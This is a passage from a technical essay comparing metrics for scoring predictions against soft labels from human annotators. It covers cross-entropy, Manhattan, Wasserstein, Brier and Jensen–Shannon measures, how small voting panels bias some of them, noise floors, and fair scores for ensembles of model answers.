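| Equal score for every perfect match | A perfect prediction scores the same on every item | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scale sensitivity | Multiplying prediction and target by a constant changes the score by no more than a power of that constant | No | Yes | Yes |

Manhattan and Euclidean distance share a column because, with two labels, one is a constant multiple of the other. If the predicted probability of a label is off by e, the Manhattan distance is 2e and the Euclidean distance is √2 × e.

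### Objections that subtraction removes

A perfect prediction's cross-entropy equals the entropy of the soft label, so it is 0.693 on an item that splits 50/50 and 0.325 on one that splits 90/10. Rizzi and colleagues consider this difference unfair. Subtracting the entropy from each score leaves a divergence of zero for both predictions and doesn't change how systems rank on the same votes.

The objection does apply to anyone who reads a raw cross-entropy as an absolute measure of quality. EXIST (2026), a competition on detecting sexism online, helps readers avoid this mistake by listing the soft labels on its leaderboard as if they were a competing system. In one task their cross-entropy is 0.1962, the lowest value any team could reach.

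Subtracting the entropy also repairs scale sensitivity, because multiplying both distributions by a constant multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence by the same constant. But it is hard to see why an evaluator would need this property, since doubled shares no longer add up to 1.

Scale sensitivity and sum invariance make more sense as defined in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017), where the outcomes move along a line and their probabilities stay the same. Sum invariance then means, for example, that the score doesn't grow if every predicted and actual rating goes up by one point. Scale sensitivity means that the score shrinks if all the ratings move closer together.

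The results change in this form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence passes when every rating moves up one point, because the probabilities stay the same. Manhattan distance also depends only on the probabilities, so it fails scale sensitivity. If everyone rates a comment 5, predictions of 4 and 1 are both at a distance of 2. In the form that Rizzi and colleagues use, sum invariance mostly repeats the requirement that equal errors get equal penalties.

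### Symmetry and distances between systems

Rizzi and colleagues show that cross-entropy is not symmetric by swapping a target and a prediction. A prediction of 50/50 scores 0.693 against a target of 83/17, while a prediction of 83/17 scores 0.979 against a target of 50/50. Most of that gap comes from the difference in entropy between the two targets. Subtracting each target's entropy leaves KL divergences of 0.237 and 0.286, so a smaller asymmetry remains.

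It is reasonable to penalize a system differently for ruling out an answer that people chose than for giving some probability to an answer that nobody chose, because a soft label records what people did and a prediction is a forecast. A system that gives no probability to an answer that one annotator in ten chose has ruled out something that happened. A system that gives 10% to an answer that nobody on a panel of five chose may be exactly right, since such a panel misses an answer with a true share of 10% about 59% of the time. The reason for wanting symmetry is that the result then doesn't depend on which distribution is called the target. This is more natural in Selten's setting, where either of two rival theories could be true, but an evaluator who wants symmetry here can use the Brier score.

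Cross-entropy violates the triangle inequality. With a target of 70/30 and predictions of 95/5 and 100/0, the cross-entropy from the target to 100/0 is 8.29, but the two steps through 95/5 add up to only 2.32. The Brier divergence also violates the inequality, with 0.18 for the direct route and 0.13 through 95/5, although its square root, the Euclidean distance, satisfies it. These violations don't affect how systems rank, because ranking requires only the distance from each prediction to the target.

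The triangle inequality has one practical use: it limits the error from measuring a system's distance to the soft label instead of to the annotator distribution. That error is at most the distance between the soft label and the annotator distribution. If the soft label is 80/20 and the annotator population splits 70/30, the measured Manhattan distance is off by at most 0.2. With small panels, this limit can be larger than the difference between two good systems.

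Transitivity is a property that nobody should want. It requires that when one prediction is closer to the target than another, the two predictions are no farther from each other than the worse one is from the target. The example has a target of 90/10 and predictions of 70/30 and 100/0. Cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon fail the requirement because they put 70/30 closer to the target, yet the two predictions are farther from each other than 100/0 is from the target. Manhattan distance seems to pass only because it puts 100/0 closer, at 0.2 from the target against 0.4 for 70/30. But the two predictions are 0.6 apart, which exceeds 0.4, so Manhattan distance also fails, as does Euclidean distance, although the table lists both as passing. Any ordinary distance fails when two predictions err in opposite directions, because they are then farther from each other than either is from the target.

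Boundedness is a better reason to avoid cross-entropy, which passes only because evaluators clip predictions of zero.

### Should equal errors get equal penalties?

One objection to cross-entropy remains, which is that it can penalize a smaller error more than a larger one. If the target is 90/10, a prediction of 100/0 is off by 10 percentage points and one of 70/30 is off by 20, yet cross-entropy gives the first a far worse score, 2.763 against 0.441. The 2.763 depends on how predictions are clipped, but the problem also occurs without clipping. A prediction of 99/1 is off by 9 points and has a log divergence of 0.14 from the target, while 75/25 is off by 15 points and has a divergence of only 0.07.

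Jensen–Shannon also puts the predictions of 100/0 and 70/30 in the "wrong" order, but by a small margin. Rizzi and colleagues report 0.1897 and 0.1801. These are square roots of the divergence they define, which would be 0.0360 and 0.0324. Taking the root doesn't change the order on a single item, but it changes averages over many items. Of the two, only the root satisfies the triangle inequality.

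Whether equal errors should receive equal penalties depends on what the prediction is for. If a platform wants to know how many of 10,000 readers a comment will offend, an error of ten percentage points miscounts 1,000 readers whether the true share is 10% or 50%. Manhattan distance suits this purpose because it penalizes both errors equally. Someone looking for rare but serious objections has more reason to use the log score, which is sensitive to ratios.

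With two labels, the Brier divergence also depends only on the size of the error, so this property doesn't favor Manhattan distance over the Brier score. The two differ in how they combine errors on several items. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on each of two comments. One system predicts 0.6 for both, and another predicts 0.7 for the first and 0.88 for the second.

| | Errors | Average Manhattan distance | Average Brier divergence |
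|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Second system | 0 and 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.032 |

The second system scores better on Manhattan distance because its total error is smaller. The first scores better on the Brier score because squaring makes one large error count for more than two moderate ones. An average Manhattan distance is also easier to explain, since half of 0.20 means the system is off by ten percentage points on average. Squaring still matters when each soft label comes from only a few votes, because a prediction other than the true share can then score better on Manhattan distance.

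*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports Manhattan distance as the average deviation from the annotators' shares. It also reports a Brier score against soft labels, because squaring makes that score "particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions". However, squaring makes the score sensitive to large errors in either direction, including underconfident ones.

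### More than two labels

Rizzi and colleagues have reservations about Manhattan and Euclidean distance when there are several labels. They propose two further requirements and show that both measures have problems meeting them.

They first ask that a prediction with the right leading label always beat one with the wrong leading label. Suppose annotators split 0%, 10%, 10% and 80% over four labels. One system predicts 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, and another predicts 0%, 10%, 50% and 40%. Only the first has the right leading label, but both are a Manhattan distance of 0.8 from the annotators' split. In a similar example, Euclidean distance favors the system with the wrong leading label, which is at a distance of 0.14, over the other, which is at 0.20.

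No measure can always penalize predictions with the wrong leading label more than those with the right one and also give smaller errors smaller penalties. If annotators split 51/49, a prediction of 49/51 has the wrong leading label but is off by only two percentage points, while a prediction of 100/0 has the right leading label but is off by 49. A team that cares about the leading label can report accuracy separately.

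The second requirement concerns errors spread over many labels. Suppose everyone chooses the same one of five labels, and two systems each give it 80%. The first puts the remaining 20% on a single wrong label, and the second puts 5% on each of the four wrong labels. Rizzi and colleagues think the first has made fewer mistakes and should score better. Manhattan distance is 0.4 for both, while Euclidean distance favors the second, with 0.22 against 0.28 for the first (lower is better). It isn't obvious that the first system deserves a better score, because it wrongly predicts that a fifth of people share a different opinion, while the second predicts only scattered dissent.

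Their last example is a stronger argument against Euclidean distance. Annotators split 30/70 between the last two of six labels. One system spreads its probability evenly over the four labels that nobody chose, and another puts all of it on the label that 30% chose. The Euclidean distances are 0.91 and 0.99, so the first system scores better even though it gives no probability to any label the annotators chose. The Brier score has the same fault, since its divergence is the square of this distance. Manhattan distance sensibly ranks the second system first, with distances of 2.0 and 1.4.

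Leonardelli and colleagues adapted Manhattan distance for a dataset in which annotators could choose more than one of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. They treat each label as a separate yes/no question and average the three distances. The formula uses only the share of annotators who chose each label, so it can't capture which labels occur together, although they say it does. Suppose half the annotators choose both "entailment" and "neutral" and the rest choose only "contradiction". Each label then has a share of 50%. The shares would be the same if half chose only "entailment" and the rest chose both "neutral" and "contradiction".

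### Measuring overlap

The same distance can also be expressed as agreement, which some readers find more familiar. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, borrowed an idea from satellite mapping, where one patch of land can be part water and part forest. Their *soft accuracy* adds up the smaller of the predicted and observed shares for each label, which always equals one minus half the Manhattan distance. For a soft label of 70/30 and a prediction of 90/10, it is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the system has predicted 80% of the annotators' judgements correctly.

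They also explain why they use the smaller of the two shares instead of their product, which some earlier work used. Multiplying the shares gives a perfect prediction of 70/30 a score of only 0.58, the same expected agreement that made the linear score reward overconfidence. With the smaller share, a perfect match with the soft label always scores 1.

Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even when a system gives a label no probability. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and neither distribution can give a label more than twice its average probability. With base-2 logarithms, this keeps the divergence between 0 and 1. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compared models with the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI, used the square root of the divergence because it is symmetric, bounded and a true distance. *SHALA-LLM*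 (2026) uses the same square root and describes it as more stable than the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For small errors, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it shares the log score's extra sensitivity near 0 and 1. Equal errors therefore don't get equal penalties, but a prediction of zero can't dominate the average. That may suit a team that cares about small minorities but expects a few careless votes.

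Kurniawan and colleagues warn that scores based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence can look too good. They prove that one minus the divergence is never lower than soft accuracy. For example, when annotators split 50/50 and a system predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.7 but one minus the divergence is above 0.9. Much of this gap comes from not taking the square root of the divergence. One minus the square root is about 0.73.

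They also tested which measures agree with expert opinion. They trained models with 13 methods to predict which of 33 areas of law apply to a person's problem, and asked 18 practising lawyers to compare the outputs of two methods at a time. They used about 1,200 comparisons to score the methods. The Jensen–Shannon measure correlated best with these scores for one of two language models, and a multi-label version of soft accuracy correlated best for the other.

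This is rare direct evidence about what experts value, but the lawyers gave their own answer before choosing the output that seemed more accurate. They may have preferred the output closest to their own view over the one that best predicted how lawyers would split. The comparison also left out the log and Brier scores.

Ease of interpretation may be a stronger reason to measure distance to the soft label than any change in the results. In *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023), a related overlap score ranked systems in the same order as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, Rizzi and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy changed most teams' ranks in the 2023 LeWiDi competition.

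Some measures compare only the amount of disagreement. *Entropy correlation*, which Plank listed in 2022 among the measures in use, measures whether a system predicts high entropy on the items where annotators' votes have high entropy. A system that reverses every split, predicting 30/70 for a comment that splits 70/30, gets a perfect correlation. Kurniawan and colleagues found it a poor guide to the lawyers' preferences. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses the average gap between the predicted entropy and the annotators' entropy, which also misses such reversals, but reports it with measures that compare the shares themselves. Two of those, Manhattan distance and total variation distance, differ only by a factor of two.

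### Wasserstein distance for ratings

Manhattan distance ignores the order of the labels, so Leonardelli and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for ratings. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When there are only two labels, one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance.

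Take again the comment that half the population rates 1 and half rates 5.

| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each rating | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All on 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All on 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If half the annotators chose 1 and half chose 5, correcting the prediction "half on 2, half on 4" means moving every rating by one point, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.0. Correcting "all on 1" means moving half the ratings by four points, so the distance is 2.0. Manhattan distance gives "half on 2, half on 4" the worst possible score because nobody chose either rating. Bellemare and colleagues describe the same limitation in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot reward a model that "gets it almost right".

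Unlike an average RPS, the average distance to the soft label can be read directly as points on the rating scale. One LeWiDi dataset has sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6, and the best team's average distance on it was 0.746. The team's predictions would match the soft labels if the predicted ratings moved by about three-quarters of a point on average.

The RPS squares the gaps at the cut points and the Wasserstein distance doesn't, so the RPS gives less weight to a small group whose ratings are far from the prediction. Suppose a system predicts that everyone will rate two comments 1. On the first comment, 10% of people answer 5, and on the second, 40% answer 2. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for both, but the RPS divergence is 0.04 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A team that worries about missing a small group of deeply offended people has a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance. Bellemare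 and colleagues prefer the squared version because of how the Wasserstein distance behaves with small samples.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the largest possible distance depends on the dataset. It is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on their paraphrase scale, which runs from −5 to 5. Dividing by the length of the scale puts both distances between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Like the RPS, the Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equally large.

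### When some categories belong together

In other label sets, the labels are grouped rather than ordered. In the EXIST competitions, annotators decide whether a post is sexist and, if so, whether its author is being sexist, reporting sexism or condemning it. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) argues that mistaking a sexist post for a harmless one is worse than confusing two kinds of sexist post. Manhattan distance penalizes these errors equally.

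Their official measure adapts the Information Contrast Measure (ICM) to soft labels. The original version compares the set of categories a system assigns, s, with the correct set, g:

ICM = 2 × IC(s) + 2 × IC(g) − 3 × IC(s and g combined)

IC stands for information content, which is higher for rarer categories. Two kinds of sexist post share the category "sexist", so combining them adds less information than combining unrelated categories, and the system is penalized less.

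When s and g are identical, the formula reduces to IC(g), so a perfect answer scores higher under ICM on an item with rare categories than on one with common categories. Rizzi and colleagues criticize cross-entropy because it too gives perfect answers different scores on different items. On the 2026 EXIST leaderboard, the soft labels themselves score 2.8488, or 1 in the normalized column.

A team could also handle groups of categories with the Wasserstein distance by choosing how far apart each pair of categories is. For example, it could set the distance between two kinds of sexist post to 1 and the distance between any sexist category and "not sexist" to 3. A perfect prediction would then score zero on every item, and the chosen distances would be visible, so anyone who disagreed with them could change them.

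## Which scores still reward honesty when only a few people have voted

Manhattan and Wasserstein distance both treat the soft label as the correct answer. With a hundred votes per item, the soft label is usually close to the annotator distribution. But most language benchmarks collect only three to five votes per item, as Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. With so few votes, a system can get a lower expected distance by predicting something other than the annotator distribution, and adding more items to the test doesn't correct this.

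### Five votes on the 70/30 comment

Suppose five people, drawn independently from the population, label the 70/30 comment. The table lists every possible result and its Manhattan distance from two predictions.

| "Offensive" votes out of five | Probability | Distance from a prediction of 0.7 | Distance from a prediction of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.2 | 0 |
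| 3 | 0.309 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Expected distance | | 0.346 | 0.334 |

Predicting 0.8 gives a smaller expected distance than predicting the true share, 0.7. Raising the prediction from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the distance by 0.2 when at least four of the five people say "offensive", which happens 52.8% of the time, and adds 0.2 otherwise.

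The median of a random quantity minimizes the average absolute error, and the mean minimizes the average squared error. The mean of the soft label is the true share, however few people vote. Its median is normally one of the shares that a panel can produce, so with five votes it is a multiple of 0.2. The Brier divergence squares the errors, so it favors the honest prediction of 0.7, which has an expected divergence of 0.084, compared with 0.104 for a prediction of 0.8.

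The next table gives the prediction with the smallest expected Manhattan distance for several true shares.

| Votes per item | True share 60% | True share 70% | True share 80% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

With three votes on an 80/20 comment, the prediction with the lowest expected distance is 1, because 51.2% of panels vote "offensive" unanimously. Its expected distance is 0.400, against 0.410 for predicting the true share. The best prediction can also be slightly too cautious, as with three votes on the 70/30 comment, where it is 0.67. In the row for ten votes, the best predictions match the true shares only because all four shares are multiples of a tenth. For a true share of 75%, the best prediction with ten votes is 0.8.

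### Distances that work for any number of votes

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues defined the property that Manhattan distance lacks. Let s be the soft label from k votes drawn independently from the annotator distribution p. A distance d is *k-proper* if

E d(p, s) ≤ E d(q, s)

for every p and every prediction q, where E stands for the average over all the panels of k people that could have voted.

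They prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every k, and the proof is short. The divergence of a prediction from the soft label is its average penalty over the votes minus the entropy of the soft label:

d(q, s) = S(q, s) − H(s)

Each vote comes from p, so the expected penalty for each vote is S(q, p), and the average over k votes has the same expected value. Averaging over panels therefore gives

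E d(q, s) = S(q, p) − E H(s)

The last term doesn't contain q. The other term is lowest at q = p because the scoring rule is proper, so the expected divergence is lowest there too.

The proof assumes that every vote comes from p, but not that the votes are independent. If two annotators always vote alike, the soft label is noisier, but the honest prediction still has the lowest expected divergence. The result covers the Brier divergence, the Cramér distance associated with the RPS, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by the observed shares.

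Wasserstein distance doesn't reliably reward honesty when there is only one observation. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues consider a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster who predicts this true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3, the average gap between two random points. A forecaster who is certain of 1/2 gets a better score, with an expected distance of 1/4. In their simulations, a prediction of k evenly spaced points beat the true distribution for k up to 25, which suggests that the distance favors models with too little spread.

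The same thing can happen on a rating scale. Suppose the population splits evenly over the ratings from 1 to 5, and each comment has one vote. Predicting the true distribution gives an expected Wasserstein distance of 1.6, while predicting that everyone will answer 3 gives a lower distance of 1.2. The RPS correctly favors the true distribution, with an expected score of 0.8 compared with 1.2.

Another counterexample is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares and which some climate researchers had recommended. When the true share was 25%, a prediction of 10% had a smaller expected distance than the honest prediction in simulations with 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 votes. With one vote, the expected distance is 0.45 for the honest prediction, 0.38 for a prediction of 10% and only 0.25 for a prediction of zero.

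Taking a square root can change which prediction scores best on average in other measures too. The Euclidean distance and its square, the Brier divergence, always rank predictions the same way against a single soft label, but their averages over panels can rank them differently. With two labels, the Euclidean distance favors 0.8 on the 70/30 comment, as the Manhattan distance does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is not k-proper either, but its error on this comment is small, with a best prediction of about 0.72 for five votes. Its square root gives 0.8 a slightly lower expected distance than 0.7 (0.147 against 0.150, with natural logarithms).

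### The same fault in training

Bellemare and colleagues studied the problem as it arises in training. Developers usually train a model by making many small changes, each of which lowers its loss on a few examples. This works if the direction of improvement computed from a few examples is correct on average. Bellemare and colleagues call this property *unbiased sample gradients*, and they want a score to have it along with sum invariance and scale sensitivity.

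| | Sum invariance | Scale sensitivity | Unbiased sample gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cramér distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rizzi and colleagues include sum invariance and scale sensitivity in their list of desirable properties, but they leave out unbiased sample gradients, which Wasserstein distance lacks. With two labels, Manhattan distance is twice the Wasserstein distance, so it lacks the property too. Their description of the target as the "real probability" of a label helps explain why they left this property out, since a soft label that equalled the true probability would have no sampling error.

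For yes/no outcomes, which Bellemare and colleagues' main theorem covers, a model that minimises the Wasserstein distance to samples of m votes does best by predicting the median observed share of yes votes, which generally differs from the true share. If the true share is above (1/2)^(1/m), more than half of all samples are unanimously yes, so the best prediction is 100% yes. That threshold is 0.794 for three votes, 0.871 for five and 0.933 for ten.

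By the same theorem, no number of votes removes the bias everywhere. For every number of votes m, there is a true share and a prediction for which the average slope of the loss, computed from samples, is wrong by at least 2/e², or about 0.27. This error is sizeable because the true slope is always 1 or −1. With more votes, errors this large occur only for predictions closer to the true share, but the range shrinks more slowly for contested comments than for near-unanimous ones. When people split evenly, the slope is still wrong by at least 1/6 for predictions up to 1/√(8m) above the true share, which is about 3.5 percentage points with 100 votes.

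Bellemare and colleagues then checked whether the bias does any harm in practice. In one experiment, the possible outcomes were 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. When they trained it on the Wasserstein distance to one sampled outcome at a time, it put most of its probability on 0. It ended up farther from the true distribution, in Wasserstein distance, than a model trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't use the spacing of the outcomes.

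In another experiment, neural networks predicted the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, from 90 numerical features. Each song has only one year, so the data resemble ratings with one vote per item. The network trained on the Cramér distance had the lowest error, even when error was measured by the Wasserstein distance to the observed year. The network trained on the Wasserstein distance did significantly worse. The Cramér network's log score was slightly worse than that of a network trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as expected.

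Bellemare and colleagues also trained image generators to complete a photograph of a face from its left half. A generator with a Wasserstein loss produced almost the same completion every time, while one based on the Cramér distance varied the hairstyle and background. They hypothesise that the pull towards certainty explains this, but the two generators also differed in how they computed the loss. The song experiment is better evidence for annotation because it used ordered outcomes and one observation per item.

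### The noise floor

A k-proper score doesn't give a perfect system zero. Rearranging the last line of the proof gives

E d(q, s) = d(q, p) + [H(p) − E H(s)]

The first term is the system's real error. The part in brackets is the *noise floor*, the expected divergence of a system that predicts the annotator distribution exactly. It is the same for every system tested on the same items. For the Brier score, the noise floor is H(p)/k. The 70/30 comment has an entropy of 0.42, so with five votes its noise floor is 0.42/5 = 0.084.

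| Votes per item | Perfect prediction, 0.7 (the noise floor) | Prediction of 0.8 | Prediction of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.084 |

A system that predicts 0.9 and is tested on 100 votes gets the same expected score as a perfect system tested on five. Comparing raw divergences from datasets with different numbers of votes can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which system is better. When a system is off by ten percentage points and is tested on five votes, most of its score is noise.

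An evaluator can estimate the floor from the votes themselves. For each item, it is

(1 − Σ_y s_y²) / (k − 1)

and the average of this estimate over all possible panels equals the true floor. For the panel that split four to one, it is 0.32/4 = 0.08. A prediction of 0.7 has a Brier divergence of 0.02 from that panel, so its corrected score is −0.06. A negative squared distance looks like a mistake, but other panels give positive values, and over all panels the corrected score of a perfect system averages zero. An evaluator who rounds the negative values up to zero would lose this.

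The estimate needs at least two votes per item. With one vote each, a thousand comments that all split people 70/30 look the same as 700 that everyone finds offensive mixed with 300 that nobody does, so the evaluator cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the score is noise. To get the floor for the RPS on ratings, the evaluator can take half of this estimate for the yes/no question at each cut point and add up the results.

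The log score has no exact correction, because the average of any estimate based on k votes is a polynomial in the true shares, and Shannon entropy isn't. A common approximation to the floor is (L − 1)/(2k), where L is the number of labels. For the 70/30 comment with five votes, it gives 0.10, and the true floor is 0.12. The approximation works badly when almost everyone agrees. For a 99/1 comment with five votes, it still gives 0.10, but the true floor is 0.03.

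Small panels add more to the expected Manhattan distance of some predictions than others, so subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't remove the effect of panel size.

Subtracting the floor doesn't change which of two systems wins on the same votes. Small panels make each comparison noisier, but more items can compensate. If all the comments split 70/30, separating a prediction of 0.7 from one of 0.8 by two standard errors takes about 67 comments with five votes each or about 336 with one vote each, which is roughly the same total number of votes. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' finding that one vote per item is enough to fit a temperature. Under Manhattan distance with five votes per comment, however, adding comments makes the less accurate prediction, 0.8, more certain to win.

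### How many votes a system needs to learn from

Kohli measured how much a model gains from each additional vote during training, using the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, each with 100 votes. For each training pair, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 of the votes and trained DeBERTa, a language model, to predict the share of them that each label received (the soft label). The baseline was the same model trained on majority labels. Every figure is an average over five versions of the model, each trained on five different draws.

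| Training votes per item | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Share of the possible gain | Entropy correlation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

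Three votes were enough for most of the improvement in divergence, but only about half of the improvement in entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is less certain on items that divide people more. Kohli explains that divergence depends mainly on the leading label's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Three votes on three labels can produce only three values of entropy. Across items, the correlation with the entropy of all 100 votes was 0.44 for three votes and 0.85 for 20.

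The pattern also appeared with a second model, RoBERTa, and on DICES-990, a set of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to other tasks.

For these results, Kohli reduced only the number of training votes and scored every model against all 100 votes on each test item. Kohli also used 100 votes per item to choose the best version of each model, so a team with three votes per item at every stage would probably gain less. Kohli did not test whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per item or on more items.

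A separate check by Kohli does show the effect of the noise floor. Here, models were trained on 80 of the 100 votes and tested on the other 20. The divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171 for the model trained on soft labels, and from 0.175 to 0.212 for the best model trained with *label smoothing*, which mixes the majority label with a small uniform share. With three labels, the approximation for the log score puts the floor at 0.01 for 100 votes and 0.05 for 20, so both divergences should rise by about 0.04 even if the models are as good as before. The gap between them hardly changed, from 0.039 to 0.041, as expected from a k-proper measure.

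The entropy correlations also fell in the same check, from 0.643 to 0.577 for soft labels and from 0.489 to 0.417 for label smoothing. Like raw divergences, correlations are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of votes.

When panels are small, adding a fraction of a vote to each answer before computing the soft label can work in training. With ten votes per item, Kohli added a third of a vote to every label and got a divergence of 0.137, close to the 0.136 from 100 votes. But doing this to the test votes would move the target, as softmax does. If an evaluator adds half a vote to each answer on the 70/30 comment, the average target with five votes is (3.5 + 0.5)/6 = 0.667 instead of 0.7.

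Dawid–Skene, the method that weights votes by each annotator's estimated error rates, distorts the split far more. Kohli applied it to ten votes per item from DICES-350, a smaller set of rated conversations. The average divergence from the full panels was 4.29, compared with 0.32 for the plain vote shares. The method assumes that each item has one true answer, so it treats most disagreement as error. Kohli acknowledges that this result counts against Dawid–Skene only if the goal is to preserve disagreement.

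### When the prediction is also a tally

In all these examples, the system outputs exact probabilities. Some systems produce only answers, so a developer may ask a language model the same question five times and use the share of each answer as the prediction. Weather services similarly run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. Forecasters call such a set of runs an *ensemble*.

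*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) showed that applying the Brier score to a tally of a model's runs usually favors overconfidence. Suppose an event has a probability of 25%. With two runs, the model with the best expected score never produces the event. With four runs, the best model produces it 17% of the time, and with eight, 21%. By the same calculation, a system that gives five answers about the 70/30 comment gets its best expected score by saying "offensive" 75% of the time.

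The reason is easiest to see when both sides are tallies. Let r be the probabilities with which the system gives each answer, m the number of answers it gives, and k the number of annotators. For independent answers and votes, the expected squared distance between the two tallies is

d(r, p) + H(r)/m + H(p)/k

The last term is the annotators' noise floor, which is the same for every system. The middle term comes from the system's own random sampling, so a system can shrink it by giving less varied answers.

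Ferro subtracts an estimate of the middle term. If t is the system's tally, the adjusted Brier score is the ordinary one minus (1 − Σ_y t_y²)/(m − 1). The subtracted term has the same formula as the annotators' noise floor. Ferro calls a score *fair* if its expected value is best when the system's answers come from the same distribution as the outcome, and the adjusted Brier score is fair. Applying the adjustment at each cut point gives a fair RPS.

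Fair scores can give a system full marks even when one of its answers is wrong. If four of its five answers are "offensive" and so is the annotator's, the Brier penalty and the adjustment are both 0.08, so they cancel and the system scores as well as if all five had been right. Ferro shows that every fair score for yes/no outcomes has to do this, at least if it is finite and ignores the order of the answers. Otherwise a system would gain by never giving a rare answer. The problem is worse on continuous scales. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that when all runs but one match the observation, the remaining run can take any value without changing the score. An "almost fair" version avoids this by mixing in a little of the ordinary score.

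The adjustment also requires the answers to be independent, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) stresses for continuous forecasts. If a language model writes the responses of five imaginary annotators in a single reply, each response can depend on the ones before it. Ferro derives a correction for answers with a known, constant correlation, but estimating the correlation from the same answers makes the score unfair again. If all the answers are copies of each other, they are effectively one answer, and a score based on one answer is fair only if it ignores the forecast.

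Whether to make the adjustment depends on what the user will receive. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which derives a correction for the log score, recommends correcting when comparing systems with different numbers of runs, or when the underlying distribution is of interest. By default, the software package scoringrules scores the sample without correction, because people usually have to base their decisions on the sample alone (*Ensemble forecasts*). In Ferro's example of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the adjustment lowered the scores by about 5% and usually didn't change which system ranked higher. A developer who can read the model's probabilities directly, or collect a hundred answers per item, can largely avoid the problem.

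### In defence of plain distances

With Manhattan distance, a small panel may cause only a modest problem in practice. On the 70/30 comment with five votes, the honest prediction and the best one differ by only about 3% in expected distance. The median of a k-vote panel's vote share is never more than about 0.69/k from the true share, so the best prediction is off by at most 14 percentage points with five votes, 3 points with 25 and 0.7 points with 100, which an evaluator using all of ChaosNLI's votes can ignore.

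Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that Wasserstein and Hellinger distance are *asymptotically proper*, meaning that predicting the true distribution is best in the limit of infinitely many votes. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a given prediction and true distribution, the slope of the Wasserstein loss approaches the correct slope as votes accumulate. But Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that it can be hard to know whether there are enough observations, and they recommend a k-proper distance for ranking models.

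More votes do not help when a system cannot tell some comments apart. Suppose it must give the same prediction for three comments, and the true shares of annotators who find them offensive are 90%, 90% and 30%. Even with unlimited votes, predicting the median, 90%, gives the smallest average Manhattan distance. The Brier score favors the mean, 70%, which is also the probability that a random annotator will call a random one of these comments offensive. A team that wants to be nearly right on most comments could reasonably prefer 90%, but a team that wants to know how many people will object needs 70%.

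A stronger defence of absolute error is that the observed votes may be the real target. If the same five moderators decide every case, their split is the complete result, not a sample from a larger group. Competition organisers can also define the task as predicting the labels in their dataset. In either case, absolute error is a legitimate measure of how far a forecast missed, and 0.8 is the best forecast for a five-person panel by that measure. It would still be a mistake to read the 0.8 as the share of all readers who would find the comment offensive.

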